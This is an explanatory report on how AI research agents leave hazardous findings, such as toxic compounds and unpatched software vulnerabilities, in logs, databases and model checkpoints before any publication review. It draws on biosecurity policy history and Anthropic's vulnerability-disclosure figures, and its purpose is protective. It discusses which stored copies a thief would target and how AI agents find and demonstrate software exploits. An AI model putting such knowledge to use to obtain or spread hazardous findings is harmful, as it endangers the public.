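# Hazardous knowledge held in agent logs, intermediate data and trained weights

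## What an automated research run leaves behind

An AI research agent is a program that uses a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, to do research with little human direction. It proposes something to try, runs the experiment or calculation, looks at the result and decides what to do next, often for days at a stretch. Each cycle leaves files behind. Most are not meant for anyone outside the project, but some may contain results that someone could use to do serious harm, such as the structure of a poison or a flaw in widely used software.

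Publication review is the usual way to catch a hazardous result before release. It checks whether a paper, dataset or model could help someone cause serious harm. But by the time anyone drafts a paper, the result may already be in logs, databases and trained models, and it will remain there even if the paper is never published. Publication review may therefore come too late. How far this is true depends on what the files contain, who can access them and whether anyone can delete them.

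In this report, a *finding* is a result that someone could use, such as a molecule, a software flaw, a method or a protocol. An *artifact* is any file a research run leaves behind, such as a log, a dataset, a saved model or a draft. Many artifacts can contain the same finding.

*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Bostrom classes the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen as a data hazard, because the danger lies in the specific details. With an idea hazard, the general idea is enough for a capable developer to work out the rest. *Dual-use research* is a related term for work with a good purpose whose results could also serve a harmful one. A team that studies how a flu strain passes between animals, in order to plan vaccines, learns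 something that could also help a person make the strain spread. Drug discovery is less obviously dual-use, but chemists who want to avoid toxic molecules need tools that predict which molecules are toxic.

### The research loop

Automated systems differ in how much of the scientific process they carry out. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) uses *agentic scientific system* for software that plans and executes research on computers, and *self-driving laboratory* for a system that chooses, performs and analyses physical experiments. An *AI Scientist* in King's full sense also forms hypotheses and revises them based on the results. When the research is purely computational, every step already happens in files, so recording it takes almost no extra work.

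The agent also needs the record, because a language model can work with only a limited amount of text at a time and a run of several days produces far more. The software around the model therefore saves the state of the research to disk, and the agent reads back what it needs.

This record usually includes the failures. The system described in *Mining the Design Space of Multi-Agent Workflows* (2026) keeps every attempt in an append-only log, whether the agent accepted it, discarded it or hit an error. The agent in *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) removed rejected hypotheses from its working code, but anyone with the research log could reconstruct them. This matters a good deal in a drug search, because a deadly compound that the agent drops from its shortlist as a failed candidate remains in the log.

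In many systems, several agents run at once and cooperate by sharing files. *MADDIE* (2026), a drug-discovery system, gives each agent its own directory but puts all molecules, targets and data in one common database. *FARS* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) splits the work by stage. One group of agents proposes ideas, others plan, run experiments and write, and all pass their output along through a shared workspace.

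OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how about 10,000 agents, working at the same time, solved a famous question about the equations of fluid flow and sent 2.7 million messages in the process. OpenAI published a write-up and a computer-checkable version of the proof. Staff had also used another AI tool to gather the most useful insights from each group of agents and pass them to other groups, so a partial result from one group could end up in the records of several. The mathematics was harmless, but a dangerous result would have spread in the same way.

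### The kinds of artifact

A *trajectory* is the full record of one agent's run, with its prompts, reasoning, tool calls, outputs and files. It includes the *reasoning trace*, the text a model writes while working towards an answer, which is often hidden from the user. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Athanor*, give an unusually complete account of what a system can keep. They set four agents to work for 104 hours on improving a small language model. Their software kept four things:

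- a journal, with one line for every accepted request and every change of state;
- the lineage of each trained model, back to the original;
- the full text of every agent session;
- the version history of each agent's workspace, including its notes.

The software automatically saved all of this to durable storage. The agents could read their teammates' workspaces, results and journals, and the operator (the person or agent in charge of the campaign) could see everything. After each campaign, the developers also read the trajectories to find slow steps and confusing commands. Zhou and colleagues suggest using such records to train future research models as well, which would carry the contents of old logs into new models.

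*Intermediate data* are what the research produces before its final output, such as candidate lists, scores and training examples. In *El Agente Fármaco*, Müller, Ghazi Vakili and colleagues (2026) built a drug-search agent around a database of this material. The database stores each molecule's structure as a line of text, along with three-dimensional models, scores and a record of which calculation produced each result. It persists across conversations and restarts. A single request can launch calculations for a whole collection of molecules. The results go into the database, and the agent receives a short summary and must request any further detail.

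The *weights* of a model are the numbers that make it up. The model that the Athanor agents trained has about four billion. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model and retrain it. *Fine-tuning* is further training of an existing model on a smaller, specialised dataset, and a *checkpoint* is a copy of the weights saved during or after training. Research agents now produce many checkpoints. The four Athanor agents ran 500 jobs, fully evaluated 174 checkpoints and fetched checkpoints from one another 57 times. They also averaged the weights of different agents' models, and of the 32 checkpoints evaluated after hour 84, 28 built on training by all four agents. One agent's choice of training data could therefore affect models that its teammates submitted.

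Some of these files disappear early. The agents often deleted checkpoints to free disk space, and large training datasets stayed on temporary disks that the system did not back up. Three of the four machines dropped out during the campaign, and anything stored only on their local disks was lost. A checkpoint in durable storage can therefore outlast its training data, which makes it harder to establish later what the model learned from. By contrast, *RSI-Master* (2026) links each starting checkpoint to the action taken, the data used, the resulting checkpoint and the evidence, so that later agents can find and reuse the work.

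An automated research run produces drafts last, and it may end before producing any. The system of Tang and colleagues wrote 166 papers in 417 hours. As it worked, it committed hypotheses, plans, code, logs and draft sections to a project on GitLab, a code-hosting site, where observers could follow its progress. Before each commit, a program scanned the experiment files for leaked passwords and similar credentials. People checked safety-relevant claims, among other things, only before the team submitted a small selection of the papers to a preprint archive, when the logs behind those papers were already available to observers.

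Practice varies between projects, but the usual arrangement is roughly this:

| Artifact | Who makes it | Where it sits | Who normally reads it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectory | The software around the agent, automatically | Durable storage, code repositories, sometimes an outside experiment-tracking service | The agent when it resumes, its teammates, developers looking for faults |
| Intermediate data | Scientific tools and the agent's own scripts | A project database, shared storage, temporary disks | Mostly other programs; agents and people see summaries and excerpts |
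| Checkpoint | Training jobs and merges | Model storage and the disks of the training machines | Nobody reads it directly; people and programs load it and run it |
| Draft | A writing agent or a human author | The shared workspace | Authors, then reviewers |

Publication review normally starts with the bottom row, though a project that releases its data or model may submit those too. Tang and colleagues gave their volunteer reviewers the code, logs and raw output behind each paper to help them catch fabricated results. Reviewers of ordinary papers seldom get that much.

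### Twenty copies of one compound

In a hypothetical run, four agents are searching for a drug against a liver disease, and all four encounter the same hazardous compound. The first agent generates the compound and rejects it because the toxicity model scores it as extremely poisonous. The second finds its entry in the shared database while looking for similar molecules. The third reads about it in a teammate's notes, and the fourth sees it when compiling a list of failures to avoid.

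The compound is now in four trajectories. The project keeps each trajectory on the machine that ran the agent, in the central archive and in a backup, which makes twelve copies. The table of candidates, which lists the compound and its score in one row, is in the project database, in an export for model training and on a colleague's drive, which adds three more. The team then fine-tunes a model on the export so that it will propose better molecules, and saves five checkpoints.

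$$4 \times 3 + 3 + 5 = 20$$

A publication reviewer would see one draft, or none if the project never produces a paper. The draft would probably report the best candidates and leave out the poisonous compound. If the draft did mention it, the reviewer could have the passage removed, but all twenty copies would remain.

The figure depends on the setup. A fifth agent that read the same entry would add three copies, while a project without backups would have four fewer. The twenty copies are also not equally useful to someone who wants the compound. A trajectory or a table row contains the structure as text, which anyone with access can search for and copy. A checkpoint doesn't store it as text, but training may, at most, have made the model more likely to output the structure, or one close to it, when a user asks in the right way. Somebody would therefore have to check all twenty places, but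 the number of usable copies is between fifteen and twenty.

### Findings that nobody has noticed

The example doesn't specify whether anyone on the project knows about the compound. A finding is *recognised* if a person responsible for the work knows it is dangerous, and *unrecognised* if it is in the artifacts but no such person has noticed it. If an agent remarks in its reasoning trace that a molecule looks alarming but nobody reads the trace, the finding is still unrecognised.

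Automated research probably produces many more results that nobody looks at than older ways of working did, because of its volume. Llompart, Guner and colleagues (2026), in *From Benchmark to Bench*, tested a drug-design agent on nine past projects from three pharmaceutical companies. The agent could write molecules itself or use a separate generating program. With the program, it explored about 100,000 more structures per project than when it wrote them itself. It kept a shortlist of about five compounds after each of five rounds, which left room for at most about 25 of those 100,000 structures, or one in 4,000.

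The database that Müller and colleagues describe also holds more than the agent reads, by design. Their agent sees only a summary of each run and short previews of the rows it requests, which keeps costs down and the model focused on its current decision. One job they mention predicts toxicity and other drug properties for 200 molecules in a single request. Every molecule is scored, whether or not the agent or anyone else reads the results.

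Training data get little more scrutiny, and an agent can train a model on data it has barely looked at. Each of the four Athanor agents read between 30 and 70 excerpts of rows in its first six hours, while its first training mixture held roughly 300,000 to 600,000 rows. The agents were good at catching format and length problems but rarely checked whether the content was correct. One planned a filter for answers that looked like noise but never ran it. None of them was looking for hazards, so the case gives little evidence of how well an agent would find them if asked to.

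An unrecognised finding may be safe if it is a passing remark in a long log, because an intruder would have to pick it out of 100,000 others. This protection is much weaker for a scored table, because the scores are meant for sorting the molecules, and anyone who can query the table can sort it by any column. The project's staff also have no reason to restrict a file they believe is routine.

Once staff recognize a hazardous finding, they can limit access to it, trace the copies and decide what to delete. But flagging it can create what Bostrom calls an attention hazard, in which pointing to potent information raises the risk even when the information was already available. A warning label on row 61,207 points anyone who can read the table to the finding, and staff messages discussing the problem are new artifacts that also contain it.

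## What publication review checks and what it misses

Publication review comes at the end of a project, when the authors, their institution or a journal's editors review the finished manuscript and sometimes the accompanying data or model. If they find a hazard, they may cut details, delay the paper, limit who receives it or reject it. These decisions affect what outsiders can read, but not the project's own files.

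### The argument

The case against relying on this check has four premises:

1. An automated research system records a finding as soon as it produces one, before anyone drafts a paper.
2. Many runs never lead to a draft, and the drafts that do appear leave out most of what the run produced.
3. People who take no part in the review can reach the records, with or without permission.
4. Someone who takes a finding from the records can use it.

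If all four hold, reviewing every paper before publication controls only one of the ways a finding can spread.

There is good evidence for most of this. The drug-design agent that Llompart and colleagues tested shortlisted only a tiny fraction of the structures it explored, and a paper on such a project would probably discuss even fewer. The paper-writing system of Tang and colleagues made its logs readable to observers before anyone had checked the papers for safety. In software security, people who find a flaw normally leave it unpublished until a fix is ready.

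It is less certain how useful a stolen log would be, and how often one would reach someone who could use it. The stronger claim, that review at publication comes at the wrong point, depends on both, because it holds only if the records account for at least as much of the total risk as publication does. If leaks from the records seldom lead to harm, they justify adding some protection there, but not moving the main check.

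### A complaint older than AI

Biologists were discussing the same problem two decades ago. The National Research Council's *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism* (2004), written by a panel of scientists, lawyers and security experts, advised the US government on how to keep biological research from helping terrorists. The panel named seven kinds of "experiments of concern", such as making an infectious agent more lethal or a vaccine useless. Under its proposal, anyone planning one would need approval from the biosafety committees that already oversaw genetic engineering at some 400 American institutions.

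The panel thus wanted the main review to happen before an experiment began. According to California Healthline's *National Research Council Calls for More Oversight of Biotechnology Research*, researchers would submit proposals to experts at their own institution, who would pass worrying ones to a national committee. By the National Research Council's summary, the panel advised the government not to regulate scientific publishing and to trust scientists and journals to screen papers themselves. The panel also warned that rules for American researchers alone would have little effect, because biological information and tools were already widespread.

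The government then created the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a committee of outside experts. In 2007 the board proposed a framework for overseeing dual-use research and advised scientists to consider the risk of misuse from the first idea to the final paper, partly because scientists communicate results long before they publish them, in grant applications, laboratory meetings and conference talks. The argument about agent logs is similar, except that in 2007 the early channels were mostly people talking to one another.

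The 2004 and 2007 proposals work best when a scientist can tell in advance what an experiment might produce. Someone who sets out to make a virus more contagious can say so on a form. But if a drug-search agent finds a poison by accident while looking for a liver treatment, a committee reviewing the project at the start would have seen nothing to object to. In such cases, the 2007 advice to keep checking as the work goes on matters more than the 2004 list of experiments.

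### The bird flu papers

Two studies of H5N1 bird flu in 2011 showed how hard it is to begin reviewing hazardous research only at publication. Ron Fouchier's team at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team at the University of Wisconsin–Madison each altered the virus so that it could pass through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people with confirmed infections, but it rarely spread from person to person. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, had paid for the work.

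The teams sent their papers to *Science* and *Nature* in August 2011, and in September Fouchier described his results at a flu conference in Malta. In December the NSABB advised the journals to publish the general conclusions but leave out the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the experiments. By then the staff of two laboratories, the funder, the conference audience, the editors and the journals' reviewers knew some or all of the results.

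In February 2012, experts at a World Health Organization meeting in Geneva concluded that publishing both papers in full after a delay would be better than publishing shortened versions at once. The American government had also found no workable way to pass the missing details only to the scientists and health officials who needed them. At the end of March, the NSABB reviewed revised manuscripts and reversed its position, voting unanimously to support full publication of Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 to support full publication of Fouchier's. The board thought the revised papers gave little immediate help to anyone planning an attack, and that the details could help health officials watch for dangerous changes in wild viruses. Both papers had appeared in full by the end of June.

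The board began its review after both teams had finished their work. It could advise on the wording of the two papers, but it had no authority over the laboratories' records or over what a few hundred flu researchers remembered from a talk. Review at that stage was still not necessarily pointless. In Bostrom's terms, the idea hazard already existed once people knew that someone had made H5N1 spread between mammals. But much of the data hazard lay in the methods and the exact genetic changes, which a conference talk conveys far less completely than a paper. Six of the eighteen voting members still thought there was something left to protect in Fouchier's manuscript.

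### What US rules cover

Since then, US policy has moved towards earlier checks. The *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Dual Use Research of Concern*, issued in May 2024, covered federally funded work with dangerous pathogens throughout a project, starting with the proposal. One of its principles was that institutions must keep evaluating both the experiment and the information it generates, because research can produce unexpected results. Institutions that failed to comply could lose federal funding.

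The policy took effect on 6 May 2025, one day after President Trump signed an order to replace it. The White House order, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025), suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" until a new policy was ready. Such research makes a pathogen more harmful, for example by helping it spread or resist treatment. NIH stopped accepting applications for it on 7 May, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. The order allowed 120 days for the new policy, which took more than fourteen months.

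The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, dated 20 July 2026, sets the rules in force in December 2026. These rules apply mainly before research begins. A lead researcher applying for federal money must state in writing whether the project meets the definition of dangerous gain-of-function research, and the institution must certify that the application is accurate. The government will not fund projects that meet the definition, and an independent board reviews those that might. Researchers must keep checking during the work. If the project may now meet the definition, they must stop at once and notify the funder within 24 hours. Violators can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years.

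The July policy is much weaker on publication. Editors who receive a manuscript on borderline research "could consider" a stricter review than usual, and authors describe their precautions if the journal asks. ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a summary from the federal office for health emergencies, says the policy is not meant to impede publication of basic or applied research. However, institutions must avoid publicly releasing information that compromises national security.

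Parts of this system are not yet running. The policy gives agencies 120 days in one passage and 180 in another to issue guidance, so the deadline is either 17 November 2026 or 16 January 2027. NIH told researchers in *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) that work it had already flagged would stay paused until the agency set its own requirements. In late November, Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a list of rule changes for its researchers, still showed no such requirements.

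For federally funded work with pathogens, then, the government already accepts that publication is too late for the main check. The gaps are in who has to follow the rules and what kind of work they cover:

| Kind of work | May 2024 policy | July 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|
| Federally funded work with dangerous pathogens | Institution and funder review it before and during the research | No federal money for dangerous gain-of-function research; independent review of borderline projects before funding |
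| Privately funded work at an institution that receives federal life-science money | Institution applies the same oversight, where the funder has authority to require it | Institution must look for such work and report it to its main federal funder each year |
| Work at a laboratory with no federal money | Voluntary oversight | Voluntary oversight, though a laboratory without it may lose eligibility for later funding |
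| Purely computational work | Voluntary review of models that could directly enable someone to design a dangerous agent | Not prohibited unless it involves a foreign country, institution or person of concern |

The July policy applies when someone seeks federal money to make or modify a dangerous agent designed on a computer. It does not prohibit the design work itself, even if the result is a new biological agent. Under the 2024 policy, the government encouraged institutions to review such work and plan how to share the results and datasets, whereas under the new one, a White House group will monitor developments where biology and AI meet. The U.S. Government acknowledges that it would need new legislation to stop all dangerous gain-of-function research in the country, including in private laboratories.

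A company running the hypothetical search for a liver drug would fall outside these rules. It takes no federal money, its work is purely computational, and the hazardous compound is a synthetic chemical, while the policy covers microorganisms, infectious material and toxins of biological origin. Software flaws are even further outside the policy's scope. Export controls may limit what the company can send abroad, but no funder will ask it to assess its records. If it submits a paper, the journal's editor may be the first outsider to consider the risk. This complicates the case against publication review, because this part of research often has no earlier check.

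Even where earlier checks exist, automated research could move too fast for them. Under the July policy, an institutional committee must review each independently reviewed project at least once a year. At its demonstrated pace, the system of Tang and colleagues would write about 3,500 papers between annual reviews. Its papers are about machine learning, and work with live viruses is far slower, but a computational search for drugs or proteins could change direction many times before the next review.

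### Copies and time

A simple model shows why the number of records matters, and how long a project keeps them. Suppose a project holds *n* copies of a finding, and each copy has the same chance *p* of compromise in any one year, whatever happens to the others. A single copy gets through one year safely with probability 1 − *p*. For all the copies to get through *t* years, this has to happen *nt* times in a row, so the chance of at least one leak is

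$$P = 1 - (1 - p)^{nt}$$

The liver-drug example had twenty copies, of which at least fifteen were certainly usable. With *p* at 1%, the formula gives these chances of a leak:

| Copies | Kept for 1 year | Kept for 5 years |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2% | 10% |
| 15 | 14% | 53% |
| 20 | 18% | 63% |

If *p* is 1%, a project that keeps twenty copies for five years is more likely than not to lose one, while a project that keeps two copies for one year has about a 2% chance. For a given *p*, the risk depends only on the number of copies multiplied by the number of years, so a team that can't shorten its retention period can get the same benefit by keeping fewer copies. Better security helps about as much. Reducing *p* to 0.1% lowers the risk for twenty copies kept for five years to about 10%.

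These numbers, including the 1%, are invented. The true figure is close to 100% for a public code repository and may be far below 1% for an encrypted backup in a locked room. The least secure copy can therefore matter more than all the rest, especially since a thief who can choose will go for the easiest one. If one of the twenty copies has a 30% chance of compromise each year, that copy alone has an 83% chance of leaking within five years.

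The assumption of independence is doubtful too. Copies often share a password, an administrator or a cloud account, so one break-in may expose them all. If all twenty copies can only leak together, the chance of a leak over five years drops to about 5%, the same as for a single copy. The 63% is too high for a project that keeps everything behind one login, though an intruder who gets through that login takes the logs, the table and the checkpoints together. Other errors make the estimate too low. Agents keep copying notes and results from one another, so *n* can grow during the project, and *p* may rise if people learn that the files contain something valuable.

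### What a paper adds to a finding

The formula gives the chance that a finding leaks. The chance of harm also depends on who receives it. A published paper reaches thousands of people, search engines index it, and libraries keep it indefinitely, while a stolen hard drive may reach only one person, who wanted to sell the laptop rather than read its files.

A paper is also easier to use. Its authors explain what they did and why it worked, leave out the dead ends and report the tests that support the result, and reviewers have usually checked it for mistakes. In the liver-drug database, by contrast, the compound's toxicity is a model's prediction, which may be wrong. Someone who stole the table would not know whether anyone could make the compound or whether it is as toxic as predicted. A paper describing its synthesis and testing would answer both questions.

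How much this matters depends on whether the agent can test its results during the run. In biology and chemistry, the decisive test usually requires a laboratory, so a purely computational record contains untested guesses. In software, the agent can test an attack on a copy of the program. If the attack works, the log contains both the flaw and the evidence for it, and a paper would add little that an attacker needs.

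Raw records are also long and badly organised, which used to protect them fairly well. A person who spent ten seconds on each of the 2.7 million messages from OpenAI's Navier–Stokes project would need 7,500 hours, or nearly four working years. This protection is weaker than it was a few years ago because a thief could have a capable model pick out the useful parts, as OpenAI's own staff did. It is weaker still if the thief knows roughly what to look for.

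The remaining objection is that a leak may never reach anyone both able and willing to cause harm. The formula can take account of this. Let *q* be the chance that a given leak reaches such a person. The chance of at least one dangerous leak is then

$$P = 1 - (1 - pq)^{nt}$$

If one leak in fifty reaches someone able and willing to misuse the finding, the risk from twenty copies kept for five years is about 2% instead of 63%. If the team publishes the finding and 10,000 people read the paper, each with a one in 100,000 chance of being such a person, there is about a 10% chance that at least one reader is able and willing to misuse it. On these figures, which are again invented, the paper carries about five times the risk of all the records together, so publication is the right point to review.

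The answer depends on *q*. If one leak in ten reaches a dangerous person, the records carry a risk of about 10%, the same as the paper. So the disagreement is largely about who obtains leaked research files. Most people read a journal for ordinary reasons, but those who break into a drug company's archive are willing to break the law, and some will be looking for exactly this kind of material. A folder exposed by accident, by contrast, may sit open for months without anyone noticing. The argument against publication review is therefore most convincing for projects that skilled thieves or foreign governments have reason to target, and much weaker for an obscure project whose files nobody wants.

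### When to act at publication

Publication review works best when a small team holds the few copies of a finding and the paper would add a good deal to it. The hazard may appear only when the paper combines several harmless results or explains a method well enough for others to follow. In that case, no single log entry would have alarmed anyone, and the manuscript is the first document in which a reviewer could see the hazard. The manuscript is also short enough for an expert to read properly.

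A company that finds a dangerous row in its database can still restrict the table and trace the copies, but a journal that retracts an article cannot delete the copies people have already downloaded. Public datasets and downloadable models are just as hard to recall. A check just before release is therefore worth having even where earlier checks exist, and it may be the only check for laboratories outside the federal rules.

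Publication review is a poor place to act when a finding is usable as soon as the system records it and many people or programs can reach the record. Examples are a scored table of molecules and a log containing a working attack on a piece of software. In such cases, a project gains more by protecting the files from the start, without needing to know which are dangerous. Keeping fewer copies, deleting them sooner and limiting who can open them lowers *n*, *t* and *p* for every finding in the archive, including those nobody has noticed. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) similarly proposes controls on whole types of pathogen data before the data become generally available to AI developers.

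For some biological findings, there is also a later chance to prevent misuse. Anyone who wants to build a virus from a design usually needs to buy synthetic DNA, and the supplier can check the order however the design got out. By July 2027, NIH-funded researchers must buy from suppliers that follow a national screening policy, according to Harvard Medical School. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic were among those who asked Congress in June 2026 to make such screening mandatory, as Nextgov reported in *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026). DNA screening doesn't help with software flaws, which attackers can use without buying any materials.

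A publication reviewer who spots a hazard can also ask the authors which other files contain it. The NSABB could not have done much with the answer in 2011, since it only gave advice, and a journal editor has no power over a laboratory's servers either. The authors' employer does have that power, but it will usually need the reviewer to tell it about the problem.

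## Software vulnerabilities found by AI and not yet published

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses them to search widely used programs for *vulnerabilities*, flaws that an attacker could use to crash a program, read private data or take control of a machine. It publishes a running count of how many possible flaws its models have found, how many it has reported and how many now have a fix. Drug companies do not normally publish how many dangerous molecules their databases hold, so these flaws are the best-measured kind of hazardous finding held in a project's files before publication.

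### Coordinated disclosure

Someone who finds a vulnerability usually tells the program's maintainers privately and gives them time to write a *patch*, a change to the code that removes the flaw, before publishing the details. This practice is called *coordinated disclosure*. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the convention is to publish 90 days after the discovery, or about 45 days after a patch becomes available if that comes sooner. The delay lets users update their software before attackers learn how the flaw works.

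In the weeks between a flaw's discovery and its publication, details of it are in the finder's files, the maintainers' inbox and the files of anyone who helped check it. This worked tolerably well when finding flaws was slow. AI now finds them faster than they can be checked, reported and fixed, so the number of unpublished flaws is growing.

### From candidate to patch

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic searched for vulnerabilities with Mythos Preview, a model it had not released to the public. Each agent works on one program in an isolated environment with no internet connection. It reads the code, runs the program to test suspected flaws, and either reports that it found nothing or writes up a flaw with a working demonstration and steps to reproduce it. Another agent then checks whether the reported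 flaw is real and important. All of this can happen before a person reads the result. The team ran about a thousand searches on the OpenBSD operating system and found several dozen flaws.

Anthropic passes candidates to six outside security firms, which reproduce each flaw, judge how severe it is and write a report for the maintainers. It also sends some candidates straight to maintainers without this check, in some cases because they ask for them. On its public dashboard, Anthropic (2026) gave these totals for 2 November 2026:

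| Stage | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 37,966 | |
| Reviewed by an outside firm | 6,376 | 17% of candidates |
| Judged valid by the firm | 6,009 | 94% of those reviewed |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 | 13% of candidates |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 | 71% of those reported |
| Patched | 629 | 12% of those reported, 1.7% of candidates |

Of the 5,087 reports, 1,862 went through an outside firm and Anthropic sent the other 3,225 directly, so the rows are not successive subsets. The firms had therefore confirmed up to 4,147 flaws that they had not reported to maintainers. Some of these are duplicates or already known, and Anthropic may have reported others itself, but it acknowledges that many confirmed bugs are still unreported because it lacks the capacity. In May, Anthropic counted 827 confirmed flaws of high or critical severity that were waiting to be reported.

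The backlog has grown. On 22 May there were 23,019 candidates, and maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 high- or critical-severity flaws reported to them. Around the start of September, the dashboard showed 26,153 candidates and 421 patches, according to Garrity's analysis for the security company VulnCheck, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026). Over the next two months, Anthropic added 11,813 candidates and the number of patches rose by 208, or about 57 new candidates for each new patch.

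Maintainers are short of time, and many are volunteers. Severe flaws found by Mythos Preview took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. Maintainers also receive reports from other sources. Willison (2026) recounts in *Just a rumour of a bug is enough* that the maintainer of rclone, a file-copying program, received about 20 security reports in the project's first ten years and more than 40 in a single month in 2026. About three-quarters of them contained something worth looking at.

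The dashboard also covers only some of the unpublished flaws, because it tracks open-source programs, whose code anyone can read. By May, Anthropic and about 50 partner organisations had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. Many of these were in the partners' own software, where outsiders cannot follow what happens to them.

### What the counts leave out

The 37,966 candidates are distinct crashes or hypotheses about flaws, not confirmed vulnerabilities. Applying the firms' 94% to the whole list would give nearly 36,000 real vulnerabilities, which is probably too high. Anthropic prioritizes the candidates that look most severe, so the reviewed ones are not a random sample. The 94% also includes previously reported bugs and bugs that maintainers are unlikely to fix, for example because normal use never reaches the faulty code.

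Anthropic explains in *About this dashboard* (2026) that the November total was lower than October's partly because many reported findings turned out to be duplicates. Garrity also cites curl, a widely used program for transferring data. Of five findings that Mythos reported in curl, three were false alarms, one was a harmless bug and one was a vulnerability.

The outside firms agreed with Claude's severity rating for 88% of 1,868 findings. Maintainers, who know how people use their software, generally gave lower ratings. Among findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Garrity found that Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. The patch count is probably too low, since some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it.

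The stock would still be large if only a small share of the candidates were real flaws. If no candidate went both to a firm and directly to a maintainer, about 28,400 had gone through neither route by November. If one in ten of those is real, the stock contains more than 2,800 vulnerabilities. Most would not yet have been recognised as real, but Claude rates the severity of each candidate during its first analysis, so a thief with the list could start with those rated most severe.

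### The ledger of hashes

Anthropic also publishes a ledger of 7,349 *hash commitments*. A hash function turns text of any length into a short, fixed-length string. The same text always gives the same string, changing one character gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to recover the text from the string. Anyone can therefore publish the string now and the text later, and readers can check that the two match.

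For each finding in the ledger, the process is as follows:

1. Anthropic writes the finding up in a fixed format. The document includes the project's name, the location of the flaw, a description, the steps to reproduce it, severity ratings and a separate hash of the demonstration file.
2. It computes a hash of this document with a standard function called SHA-3-512.
3. Before it notifies the maintainers, it publishes only the hash and a date.
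4. After it has sent the report, it adds the status, the severity ratings and the date of discovery.
5. When the disclosure period ends, it adds the project's name and the type of bug, and normally releases the document so that anyone can compute the hash again.

A matching hash proves that the document existed in exactly that form when the hash became public, so Anthropic cannot invent a discovery or rewrite its description afterwards. Carlini and colleagues introduced the commitments in April because more than 99% of the flaws were unpatched and readers had no other way to hold the company to its claims.

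A matching hash does not prove that the flaw is real, that an AI found it or that nobody else knows about it. The date in the ledger comes from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day Anthropic computed the hash, so outsiders can rely only on the day the hash was published. By early September, Anthropic had updated the ledger only twice, in bulk. The ledger is also incomplete. Its 7,349 entries equal about 19% of the candidates, and an outsider could not tell if Anthropic lost, deleted or ignored one of the others. Garrity found 202 fixed findings in the ledger when the dashboard showed 421.

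The method suits software flaws because each document is long and contains many details an outsider could not guess. It would be riskier for the compound in the liver-drug example. If the project published a hash of its structure alone, anyone with a list of 100,000 suspected poisons could hash each one and look for a match. Adding a long random string to the text before hashing it prevents this.

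A ledger of this kind protects the published record but not the logs behind it. A thief could copy the agents' files and learn the flaws without changing any hash. The commitments also require the developer to keep some hazardous text, because it must preserve an exact copy of each document until the document is revealed.

### What the disclosure policies say about storage

Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* mostly covers when the company discloses flaws, and has no rules on where it stores findings, who may open them or when it deletes them. A 90-day deadline applies to flaws reported before 1 January 2027. For flaws reported from then on, Anthropic aims to share details within 30 days if they are high or critical and 45 days otherwise, or when a patch comes out if that is sooner. It will usually wait 30 days after a patch before publishing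 the full technical details.

A shorter deadline reduces how long a reported flaw stays secret, but it may also expose flaws that overworked maintainers have not yet fixed. It does not affect candidate flaws still in the queue. Carlini and colleagues counted the old deadline from the day Anthropic reported a flaw, so unreported flaws had no deadline.

OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) gives slightly more detail on access. Disclosure messages go through a mailing list that only certain staff can read, and a programme manager keeps the records. But OpenAI sets no firm timetable for publication and usually waits for the maintainer's consent, so a flaw could stay in its files for years. The policy does not cover deletion or the logs of the agents that find the flaws. Both companies may have stricter internal rules, but outsiders cannot check them, and people gained unauthorised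 access to Mythos Preview itself in April 2026.

Other organisations also hold copies of unpublished findings. Anthropic's partners had to keep their findings within the programme until May 2026, but may now share them with regulators, maintainers and others, Quartz (2026) reported. In June, about 20 founding members, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, launched Akrites, a shared team that handles flaws in critical open-source projects, according to the newsletter *Policy Pulse* (2026). Saini, in *Security and Vendor response*, criticises a related commercial model in which companies pool AI-found flaws privately and give the fixes to paying subscribers or selected members first. Pooling may reduce duplicate reports and spare maintainers some work, but it also creates a more attractive target for thieves by putting many unpatched flaws in one place.

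### A secret that lasted two months

Outsiders can learn very little about a flaw from the ledger before the flaw is published. Google tried a method that reveals more. In March 2026, Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues announced in *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* a way for a future quantum computer to break the cryptography that protects Bitcoin and much else using fewer computing resources. They published the resources the attack would need but withheld the *circuits*, the exact sequences of operations it uses.

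In place of the circuits, the team published a *zero-knowledge proof*, which convinces a reader that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. A hash shows only that some text exists, whereas this proof was meant to show that the team had circuits which did a crucial step of the attack correctly on thousands of random inputs, within a stated number of operations and *qubits*, the basic units of a quantum computer. People had designed these circuits, but a developer could publish the same kind of proof for an AI's discovery.

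*We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (Trail of Bits, 2026) describes how, in April, engineers exploited mistakes in Google's checking software to produce a false proof with better figures than Google's own. Google fixed the mistakes, and its scientific result was unaffected.

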